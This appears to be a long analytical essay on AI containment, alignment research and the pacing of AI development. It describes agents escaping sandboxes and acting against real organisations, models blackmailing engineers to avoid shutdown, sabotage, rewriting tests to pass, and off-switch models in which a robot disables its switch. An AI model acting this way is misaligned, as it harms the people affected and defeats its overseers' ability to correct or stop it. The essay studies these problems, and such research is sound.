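Part of the argument is about the burden of proof. Computer scientists usually check that a problem is solvable before they put resources into solving it, but Yampolskiy found no proof, or even a rigorous argument, that people can control a superintelligence. This is a fair criticism of a field that often assumes a solution exists, though the lack of a proof doesn't show that control is impossible.

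Yampolskiy also concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He reasons that a solution to the hardest version of the problem would also solve the easier ones, and that progress will eventually force people to face the hardest version. The first point is right, but even if nobody can control a self-improving superintelligence, people might still be able to control a system that is somewhat better than they are at research. Yampolskiy himself says that a program for playing tic-tac-toe is fully controllable, and leaves the cases in between for later work. The second point assumes that people will build a self-improving superintelligence, but they might decide not to.

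The paper quotes Yudkowsky's distinction between two meanings of "impossible". One is that a proof rules something out, given certain axioms. The other is "I can't see any way to do that". Yampolskiy wants to establish impossibility in the first sense. He can do this for perfect control of arbitrary programs, but the case against containing a particular superintelligence by particular means is closer to the second sense, even though many able people have looked for a way and failed.

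Yampolskiy had argued that a confined AI should never be released. Chalmers doubted this in his reply to critics, reasoning that somebody will probably build an unconfined system eventually and that it would be better if the first one were benign. If he is right, even a perfect container would not solve the problem for long, because it would hold only the systems that people chose to put in it.

### Barriers that only need to hold for a while

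The natural reply to Chalmers and Yampolskiy is that even a superintelligence has physical limits. It cannot send a message through a cable that does not exist, and however quickly it thinks, it has to wait for experiments and deliveries. Chan and colleagues mention such delays as a reason why even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology very much. A large model that escaped would also need many chips to run on, and someone might notice that they were in use.

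It is unclear how reassuring this is. People can list only the limits they already understand, and a superintelligence would presumably look for any they had got wrong. For example, someone in 1900 could have explained why a sealed room was secure without knowing that electronic equipment inside it might leak radio signals.

An imperfect barrier can still be valuable. Suppose a contained system has a fixed chance of escaping each month. The table shows the chance that it is still contained after different periods.

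| Chance of escape each month | Contained after 6 months | After 2 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74% | 29% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 94% | 79% | 30% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 89% |

A container with a 1% monthly risk is fairly good for six months of testing and bad as a permanent home.

The figures are only an illustration, and a fixed monthly risk is probably too optimistic for a system that is getting more capable. During an intelligence explosion, the risk could rise each month while the container stayed the same. A system might also behave well until it had found a reliable way out, so a long period of good behavior would not be much evidence of safety. The extra months are useful only if people learn something in that time that makes the system safer.

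The practical claim against superintelligence is therefore the hardest of the three to assess. Nobody has proved it or can test it. But the claim seems probable enough that no sensible developer would rely on containment alone, and premise (4) of the combined argument requires little more than that.

### The failures of 2026

The evidence that containment fails under ordinary working conditions is much better, because it has already happened. Three organisations published accounts in the summer of 2026:

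- OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents that hacked into Hugging Face in July had got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet, and had also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.
- Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during tests involving an outside organisation's environment and gained unauthorised access to real systems.
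- AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 10 test runs out of 122 in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

Of the three cases, only OpenAI's was an escape in the strict sense. Anthropic says that someone had left internet access open by mistake, so its models did not need to break out to reach the internet. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, and reports that none of them tried to break out of the sandbox separating them from its other systems.

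That is a rather damning result for current practice, since all three organisations specialise in this kind of system and were testing for dangerous abilities at the time. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models, and admits it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. The actions went on for about three days before AISI's general security monitoring raised an alert. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. In the most serious case, a member of the public had already refused to cooperate with the agent, and AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

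Properly configured barriers did somewhat better. Anthropic searched the transcripts of its recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox to reach something outside. It did find configuration mistakes that models had used, but none of these led to a compromise of outside systems.

The three cases are a poor guide to how often agents misbehave in everyday use. The developers had reduced or switched off some of the usual safeguards, and cybersecurity tests reward a model for getting around obstacles. Of the 19 unsanctioned actions AISI counted, 17 came from one model. AISI cannot yet tell when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

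These cases are a poor small-scale test of whether people could contain a superintelligence. If agents can already get out of containers like these, a superintelligence certainly could, so ordinary practice would not hold one. But the cases do not show that an isolated computer with verified software and a careful staff would also fail, because none of them involved such a setup.

People eventually noticed and stopped the agents, but that is not very reassuring either. The public record includes only the failures that somebody detected, and more capable systems might be better at avoiding notice. Chan and colleagues warn that such systems might also keep running outside their operators' computers, in networks that would be hard to shut down.

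## From these arguments to alignment research

If nobody can count on containing a superintelligence, its goals have to be right when it arrives. That makes alignment important, but the case for working on it years in advance rests on three further claims: some of the research can't be sped up, a failure may be impossible to correct, and each generation of AI may pass its faults on to the next.

### Why an early start might matter

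AI would speed up alignment research during an intelligence explosion, as it would other laboratory work, but alignment could still fall behind because some steps would not speed up. Suppose a safety project takes two years today, including six months of waiting for a long trial to finish or a legislature to vote. If AI does the other eighteen months of work ten times faster, the project takes about eight months. But if AI progress is also ten times faster, developers make six and a half years' worth of progress at today's rate before the project is finished, instead of two years' worth.

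Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the related point that if development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study the models at each level of ability before stronger ones replace them. Faster research could make up for this, but they expect competition to push both human and AI labour towards making models more capable.

An early start can also affect which systems people build. MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, a talk that Nate Soares gave at Google in 2017, argues that some lines of AI research may lead to systems that are much easier to align than others. Advice about which line to pursue is presumably less useful once the industry has spent billions on one of them.

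The claim about correction depends on premise (4). Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, compares a power-seeking AI system with contamination from a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread or to stop people from removing it. The AI system would try to do both, so its makers might never get the chance to fix the design.

### Faults that pass to the next generation

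Today's models misbehave only occasionally. Anthropic warns that as models build their successors, misbehaviour could become more frequent and less understood until people lose control of the models.

Suppose each generation has a 99% chance of preserving the goals its makers intended, and a lost goal never comes back. The chance that the intended goals survive n generations is then 0.99ⁿ, which is about 60% after 50 generations and less than 1% after 500. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, does the same calculation in the newsletter Import AI (2026) with a method that works 99.9% of the time, and gets about 95% after 50 generations and 60% after 500.

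Fifty generations would take more than twelve years if each training run lasted three months. The calculation is more worrying if an explosion makes generations much shorter, or if systems alter themselves many times between training runs.

It also leaves out repair. An argument in *Sharp left turn discourse: an opinionated review* is more hopeful because developers gain experience with each generation, and can add whatever they find missing to the training of the next. Let b be the chance that they repair an existing fault in any one generation. If P is the chance that the goals are intact now, the chance in the next generation is

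0.99 × P + b × (1 − P)

Without repair, P falls towards zero. With repair, it settles at b/(b + 0.01).

| Chance of repairing a fault in each generation | Goals intact after 50 generations | After 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60.5% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 68% | 50% |
| 10% | 91% | 91% |
| 50% | 98% | 98% |

Developers can therefore stop the decline with even a modest ability to find and fix faults, so the compounding argument is weaker than it first appears.

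The table is too optimistic in assuming that a fault does no permanent damage before somebody repairs it. When the chance of repair is 10%, a fault lasts ten generations on average. The hopeful argument also comes with the concession that it could fail if systems improve themselves without people in the loop. If faulty systems check their own successors, b could fall to almost zero. Alignment research can therefore help by making faults rarer and by making them easier to find and fix.

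### Is the work premature?

These arguments show why early answers would be valuable, but they do not show that anyone can find them early. Ng raised this objection when he compared the subject to overpopulation on Mars, along with the objection that the problem was remote.

Hanson makes a more careful case for waiting. He argues that the main reason to work on AI risk early is the prospect of a sudden takeoff, which he considers unlikely. If AI improves gradually, the people who face the problem later will be richer and will know what the systems look like.

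MIRI's early work is a fair test of this objection, because its researchers tried to solve alignment problems on paper before anyone had a capable system. In the talk, Soares imagines a broom that gets a score of 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The broom has a reason to stop anyone from pressing its suspend button, because a suspended broom fills no cauldrons. If its makers give it points for being suspended, it may try to get somebody to press the button. One proposed solution adds a correction, θ, to the score for being suspended:

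θ = best expected score with the button off − best expected score with the button on

If the broom expects 0.9 from filling the cauldron and 1 from suspension, θ is −0.1. Adding θ to the value of suspension makes it 0.9 as well, so the broom has no reason to press the button or to stop others from pressing it. But it also has no reason to keep the button working, so it would accept a software update that deleted the button's code because it seemed useless. MIRI had found no design that avoided all of these problems.

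That work made the problem clearer without solving it. It also assumed that a system has an explicit score to maximise, which doesn't describe today's models well. Researchers could not have tested some of today's best methods in 2015, because those methods need a model that can discuss an ethical dilemma. Hanson's advice looks fairly good for those methods. But researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback when models were far weaker, and developers still rely on it.

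As of 2026, Ng's objection is much weaker, because AI does a growing share of AI research and people know how to run useful alignment experiments on current models. The objection still applies to superintelligence, because nobody has a superintelligent system to study.

### Does alignment research need the latest systems?

Some people draw the opposite lesson from this history, arguing that slowing down AI would also slow alignment research because that research needs capable models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, give two reasons for this view: results from weak systems may not carry over to strong ones, and strong systems can do some of the research.

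Their reply uses a simple model that Carlsmith proposed in 2025. A developer has a *safety range*, the highest level of ability that it can handle safely, and a *capability frontier*, the highest level it has reached. The developer is safe as long as the frontier stays inside the range. Much safety research measures where the two lie. Racing reduces the value of this research, which is supposed to make racing safe. If a test shows that a new model is outside the safety range, the result is of little use to a company under too much competitive pressure to hold the model back.

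The view that alignment depends on frontier systems still seems partly right, but it supports giving researchers plenty of time with each new system rather than having developers hurry to build the next one.

Alignment research can also speed up capabilities. The commercial success of training on human feedback, for example, helped pay for stronger models. In Carlsmith's terms, research makes things safer only if it extends the safety range more than it advances the capability frontier. Nobody has a good way to measure this. Tests for hidden misbehaviour probably do little to advance the frontier, but an agent that can run alignment experiments can probably run other AI experiments too.

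### What current methods achieve

The best evidence for premise (5), that work done beforehand can change the outcome, comes from experiments on real models. Anthropic had found that models from many companies sometimes did something seriously wrong in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this fault. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing people for crimes.

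Training the model on about 10,000 examples in which it behaves well in similar dilemmas reduced the rate only to 15%. When the researchers chose examples in which the model also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

The researchers got better results from examples in which a user faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice. About 3 million tokens of this advice reduced the rate to roughly zero, matching the result of 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the test. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. Without this rewriting, the rate was 19%.

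Training on advice also improved Claude's results in separate audits of its behaviour, while training directly on dilemmas like those in the test did not. Kutasov and colleagues consider the direct method risky because it makes the fault harder to detect without doing much to reduce misbehaviour in general.

The researchers think gaps in Claude's safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, caused the fault. The model treated an unfamiliar situation as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in fiction might. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about an AI behaving well, and its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

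This is good evidence that research can change how a model behaves in situations unlike its training. But the methods address only some of the causes of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe the methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks reward cheating, which is the problem with the coding agent that rewrites its tests. They tested mostly small and medium-sized models, and call aligning superintelligent models "still an unsolved problem".

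Jack Lindsey, also at Anthropic, is more pessimistic. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some training generalises and some does not. Developers still have to find out which training generalises for each new model.

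Lindsey's team studies what happens inside a model. The team used to aim for a complete understanding of how neural networks work, but now concentrates on research that could help within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind.

One reason for the change at Anthropic is that developers may become less able to catch problems by reading what a model writes. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The chance of finding and repairing a fault, which was part of the earlier calculation, could fall as models improve unless tools for looking inside them also improve.

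Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that OpenAI and Anthropic are already investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models did something that outside evaluators would consider problematic, though most are not known to have caused harm. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models were pretty well aligned but that he was very worried about future ones, and both views still seem reasonable.

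### Could AI do the alignment research?

If AI can speed up capabilities research, it might speed up alignment research by as much. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) makes automated alignment research central to its plan for solving the alignment problem. Anthropic's April 2026 experiment on supervising stronger models made the idea look practical, although the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

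A follow-up had more success on that point. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents to work on ten known faults, including deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour on a single chip, and used the benchmark scores to look for improvements. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help.

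All ten faults have public benchmarks, so the agents could tell whether a method worked. Chen and colleagues distinguish these faults from problems such as supervising a system whose work people cannot reliably check. On such problems, an automated researcher could make a mistake, or deliberately mislead people, without anyone noticing. Aligning a superintelligence probably involves many problems of this kind, and people would have to trust automated researchers with them before knowing how to make AI trustworthy.

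Automated alignment research is most useful for reducing known faults and building better tests. It may also be the only way for alignment research to keep up during an intelligence explosion. Both are reasons to develop and check the method now, while people can still follow what the agents do.

### Does the case need an explosion?

Carlsmith's 2021 argument for taking AI risk seriously does not mention an intelligence explosion. It has six premises, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true. By 2070:

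1. People will be able to build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
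4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that do great harm, for example more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage.
5. This will continue until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the overall probability at about 5% in April 2021 and at more than 10% a year later. Such estimates are very sensitive to the probability assigned to each premise. If each premise had a 60% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the overall probability would be about 5%, and at 70% each it would be about 12%.

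Carlsmith deliberately put less weight than some earlier writers on rapid self-improvement and on one actor dominating the world. He also tried to avoid relying on the idea that AI systems maximise a fixed quantity. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalls that his team at the funder Open Philanthropy summarised the four hypotheses it was investigating, only one of which was about speed, as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad".

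An explosion would still strengthen the argument, because it would leave less time to respond to early failures and so make premise 5 of Carlsmith's list more likely. But alignment research could be urgent without one. Carlsmith allowed until 2070 for suitable systems to appear, and AI already outperforms leading experts at some scientific tasks and plans its own work for hours. If steady progress produces systems that meet his description within a few years, researchers will have little time anyway.

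### How the arguments have shifted

Carlsmith's version is part of a longer change in the arguments for worrying about misaligned AI. As he notes, Tom Adamczewski, Ben Garfinkel and Richard Ngo each suggested in 2019 that these arguments had shifted, though Ngo's views have since changed. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had relied heavily on a sudden takeoff that would leave one system in charge. Many later writers expected gradual progress and several powerful systems, but still recommended alignment research.

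When people keep a conclusion after giving up its original premises, some suspicion is reasonable, because those who have built careers on it may be looking for new reasons to keep it. But the conclusion may also have been right, and the early writers may have chosen a needlessly specific argument for it. Carlsmith takes roughly this view. He sees some drift, but thinks the basic worry has stayed the same: advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and if their objectives were wrong, they might have reasons to take power from people.

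He seems right about the basic worry, but the change still matters for deciding what to work on. Someone who expects a single program to rewrite itself overnight has reason to work on theory, since there would be no time for experiments, while someone who expects a series of gradually improving models has more reason to test and retrain existing ones. Most research at the leading companies is now of this practical kind.

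The older argument has also returned in a different form. In 2026, researchers modelled an intelligence explosion that takes place over months, across a whole company's chips and staff. That might leave some time for experiments, but less with each generation.

### The same premises support slowing down

If a system might be impossible to control, people can reduce the risk by learning to align it or by not building it yet. The combined argument gives no reason to prefer research over delay, and a delay is most useful if researchers spend it working on alignment. Even MIRI has moved much closer to favouring delay. In *Import AI 421*, Clark describes a paper by MIRI researchers on the technical tools that governments would need to slow or stop AI progress.

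In 2025, the philosophers Simon Friederich and Leonard Dung criticized leading AI companies for describing alignment as a mainly technical problem that they can solve and then move on from. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum develop this point into an argument against an AI race. Even if technical alignment succeeded, misuse, preventive war and a gradual handover of power to AI would remain dangers. Laws, treaties and institutions would have to address these dangers, but they need time and openness, and a race reduces both.

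They also doubt that the winner of a race could keep its lead. Most people put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of security. Only level five would stop the most determined efforts of a well-resourced state, so a rival could steal a model instead of building one.

Delay also has drawbacks, since it postpones medical treatments and other benefits, and a company that slows down alone may let a less careful one take the lead. Anthropic said in June that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Verification is the hard part, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and the hardware has many other uses. An agreement would also have to specify what triggers a pause, what ends it, and who decides.

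### Proposals to pace AI development

Chan and colleagues recommend three priorities for governments. The most immediate is to find out what is happening inside AI companies, through standard reports on how much research AI does and how fast models are improving. Governments could also place independent auditors inside the companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places inspectors at nuclear power plants.

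Their second priority is to develop ways to control the pace. Governments could limit how much capabilities may increase in a given period, require better monitoring before automated research expands, and prepare to pause particular work in data centres. The remaining priority is to help society adapt, for example with emergency plans and better defences against biological attacks. The month before, the think tank IFP had published 23 policy ideas of its own. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes them as "low-regret", meaning they should be worth doing even if the worst fears prove wrong.

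In the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 AI company employees similarly asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes rules for frontier developers in the November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block dangerous training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

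This wait would set a minimum generation time, and in Ord's analysis such a minimum prevents runaway growth. It would allow at most four to six such generations a year, so 50 would take at least eight years. Progress could still be very fast if each generation were a large improvement, and 60 days may not be enough to understand a serious fault. But the rule is simple and gives researchers time with each new system before its successor arrives.

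OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested at the end of November that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They proposed perplexity as a yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10.

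Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that the limit would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. That would be unfortunate, since a model can earn rewards by cheating during reinforcement learning.

### The charge of regulatory capture

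David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape rules to serve themselves instead of the public. He had made the same accusation before, and Anthropic rejects it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, gives some reasons to doubt the company's motives. Anthropic's June call for a coordinated pause came a week after it filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. In February it had dropped its promise never to train a system without guaranteeing in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Kaplan said then that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone".

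The accusation should be taken seriously, because large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones, and a slowdown tends to preserve the lead of whoever is ahead. Chan and colleagues themselves warn that a government could use badly designed rules to slow every company except one it favours.

A warning can be true even if the company giving it profits from it, and Hinton and Bengio, who do not work for an AI developer, support many of the same measures. It is more useful to ask who a proposal would restrict. Amodei's rules would apply mainly to the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and a waiting period for frontier systems would barely affect a small firm far from the frontier. The details could still favour the companies that help write them. For example, Anthropic heavily redacted METR's study, and evaluators with legal powers would be a better check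 only if companies did not control what the evaluators could publish.

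## Alignment as a problem of cooperation

There is also a case for alignment research even without an intelligence explosion or a failure of containment, because machines already act on incomplete information about what people want. Russell's *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* describes a hypothetical household robot that cooks the family cat for dinner because it considers the cat's nutritional value but not its sentimental value. Containing the robot would not help, since it has to be in the kitchen to be useful. One such accident could ruin the industry, so companies have a commercial reason to solve the problem long before anyone builds a superintelligence.

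"Cooperation" covers two different problems here. The first is for a machine to find out what one person wants and help with it. The second is for many people and machines with different interests to reach arrangements that are good for all of them. An assistant that serves its user perfectly can still make things worse for everybody else. For example, it could book tables at ten restaurants so that its user can choose at the last minute, leaving nine tables empty.

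### Learning what a person wants

In 1960, Wiener advised us to be quite sure of the purpose we put into a machine. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) suggests building machines that work out the right purpose as they go, instead of giving them a specific one. Researchers now usually call the paper's model an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants, written θ (theta). The person knows θ, at least in the sense of acting on it. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and updates these probabilities by watching the person.

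The model extends inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a person's goals from their behaviour. That method has two flaws when used alone. A robot that watches its owner make coffee every morning might adopt the goal of getting coffee for itself, which would not help the owner. A person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is also a poor teacher, because she never shows the robot where the spare coffee is or what to do if somebody leaves the pot on the heat.

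Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the second flaw with an example. A person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 50 paperclips and 50 staples, or 90 of one kind. Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 to her and a paperclip 0.49. Her best immediate choice is two staples, worth 1.02. But if the robot assumes that she is doing what is best at that moment, it will conclude that she much prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own items, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

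So the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, although nobody programmed in either behaviour. This is the model's main attraction. It also means a robot that takes people's behaviour at face value will misread anyone who is trying to teach it.

### The off-switch game

Russell's coffee-fetching machine had a reason to avoid being switched off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask whether uncertainty about θ removes that reason. Their robot can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or press the switch.

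Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and being off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. If the robot waits, an informed person will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average, so the robot does best by leaving the switch alone.

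Now suppose the robot is 98% sure that the action is good, and the person makes the wrong choice 10% of the time. Acting at once is worth 9.4. Waiting is worth 0.98 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.02 × 0.1 × 20 = 8.78, because the person stops 10% of good actions by mistake. The robot now does better by disabling the switch.

| Chance that the action is good | Act at once | Switch off | Defer to a person who never errs | Defer to a person who errs 10% of the time |
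|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 98% | 9.4 | 0 | 9.8 | 8.78 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, whatever the probabilities, deferring to a person who never errs is at least as good as the alternatives. The robot treats the switch as a source of information, because a person who presses it reveals that the action was bad. A power cut caused by lightning would not provide this information. The more unsure the robot is about the action, the more human error it can tolerate. In this example, if the action has a 60% chance of being good, the robot keeps deferring until the person errs about 43% of the time, but if the chance is 98%, it defers only until the error rate reaches about 4%.

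A machine should sometimes not defer to humans. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch. But the same reasoning applies to any machine that is confident in its own judgement and doubts ours, whether or not it is right.

Designers could make the robot less confident, but a robot that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants is less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. The model also assumes that the person's decision is the only source of information. If there are others, the robot may do better by disabling the switch, learning what it can elsewhere, and then deciding for itself. This seems a serious limitation for a very capable system, which could learn a great deal about people without asking them and would have less reason to defer as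 it learned more.

Later work generalizes the model without removing this dependence. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out what the robot will do for any pattern of beliefs and human errors. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when people's rationality is limited, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want.

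### What if the robot's model is wrong?

An off switch is mainly for cases in which something has gone wrong. Carey (2017) argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that the argument from uncertainty fails in just these cases. In Carey's example, an action is worth 2 to the person if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, and both values are equally likely. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error that makes the robot calculate +54 instead of −50.

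A robot with this error is still uncertain about θ and learns about it from the person's orders. But it evaluates the action as good whatever θ is, so no order can change its decision, even an order to shut down. The error and the harmful value of θ coincide 5% of the time, and the person loses 50 each time. Her average loss is therefore 2.5, while the most she can gain in the game is 2, so she would be better off without the robot.

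If the programmers make the robot shut down on command, whatever it calculates, she can get an average of 0.9 instead. But a faulty robot may then find a way to avoid situations in which the command works. Rewarding it for shutting down does not solve this, because even a robot without the error would then have an incentive to get itself switched off, like Soares's broom. Carey concludes that the shutdown mechanism should be small and simple enough to verify, and should work even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. The robot must also have no incentive to remove the mechanism.

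Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) had already studied some of these errors in *Should Robots be Obedient?*. They show that when people make mistakes, a robot with a correct model serves them better by sometimes disobeying. But if the model leaves out something people care about, the robot will disobey too often. Adding irrelevant considerations makes it more obedient, so they recommend giving robots models that are too rich rather than too simple, and erring on the side of obedience. They also suggest that a robot follow orders for a while and check whether its model would have predicted them. If not, it should keep obeying.

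Carey replies that the test can fail too. Suppose the robot's model cannot distinguish a good action, which the person always orders, from a bad one, which the robot always performs. The robot will find that it predicts her orders perfectly. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will pass the test and then ignore every command to stop.

The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes this exchange as a debate over whether the robot's disobedience is a feature or a bug. It can be either, depending on whether the robot's model is right, which the robot cannot always tell. Uncertainty about θ therefore seems a good default for a machine but a poor substitute for a switch that works whether or not the model is right. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) responds with a proof that a small set of specified rewards guarantees that an agent accepts correction in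 a version of the game. Developers would still have to get those rewards into a trained system.

Even a correct model and a perfectly rational person may not be enough if each side knows something that the other does not. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant that has some code for deleting files. The person knows whether her operating system is old or new, and the assistant knows which of the two the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely:

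| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best by allowing the code only on the new system, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, since the worst result from old code is −1. Bypassing the person benefits them here, so avoiding oversight is not a reliable sign that an assistant is dangerous. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the person more information, the obvious remedy, can make the assistant defer less.

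Full communication would solve this problem, since whichever side knew everything could decide. *Human Control* (2023) similarly proves that an assistance-game agent will shut down when it should if, among other conditions, it knows everything the person observes and she never asks for an unnecessary shutdown, a condition few real users would meet.

### From toy games to working assistants

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only when there were about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, in which an assistant that can't see the plan helps a person build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft. Standard reinforcement learning failed because most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. The paper's method, also called AssistanceZero,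 learns to predict the plan and the person's next actions, and uses those predictions to decide what to do.

With a simulated builder, the assistant placed about 26% of the house, and the builder needed 179 actions instead of 245. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert helper placed about 3% and saved the builder only about four actions. Real people rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They particularly liked how it learned from corrections. For example, if it built the walls too high and the player removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

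Laidlaw and colleagues see assistance games as a possible replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In an assistance game, the reward depends on whether the person's goal is met rather than on whether she approves of the answer. For a coding assistant, they suggest defining that goal by tests the user does not see, which would give the assistant a reason to look for bugs the user would miss. Hidden tests would help with the agent that rewrites its tests only if the agent cannot access them.

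*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same theory to language models. Its system, REVOIR, lists several things that a user might mean, simulates the answers to a possible question, and asks the question only if the expected improvement is worth the user's time. The calculation is similar to the one in the off-switch game, where waiting is valuable because the person's response is informative. In a test of household planning, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR.

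Ordinary reasoning models did worse at this, and generally asked for less clarification as their reasoning effort increased. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (Ali, Sieker and colleagues, 2026) found a related weakness in three models that handle both images and text. The models often failed to ask for clarification when they were unsure what the speaker meant, even in simple tasks and when instructed to ask. More capable models may therefore not become better at deferring unless developers train them to do so.

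These results show that assistance games can be useful, but they are weak evidence about superintelligence. In Minecraft, every possible goal is an arrangement of blocks, so the assistant's list of goals is certain to include the right one. Nobody has such a list for human values, and Carey's objection concerns cases where the right answer is missing. Another language model simulated REVOIR's users. Russell accepts that learning from real behaviour is harder, because people do not always act on their values. For example, a chess player can make losing moves while trying to win.

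### Many people and many machines

Problems of cooperation arise when a machine serves several people who disagree, and when machines that serve different people interact. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), by Allan Dafoe and colleagues, helped to establish research on these problems as a field. It groups the abilities needed for cooperation under understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. When two delivery robots meet in a narrow corridor, each may predict where the other is going, signal its own plan, or promise to give way next time. A simple institution, such as a rule that everyone keeps to the right, makes most of this unnecessary.

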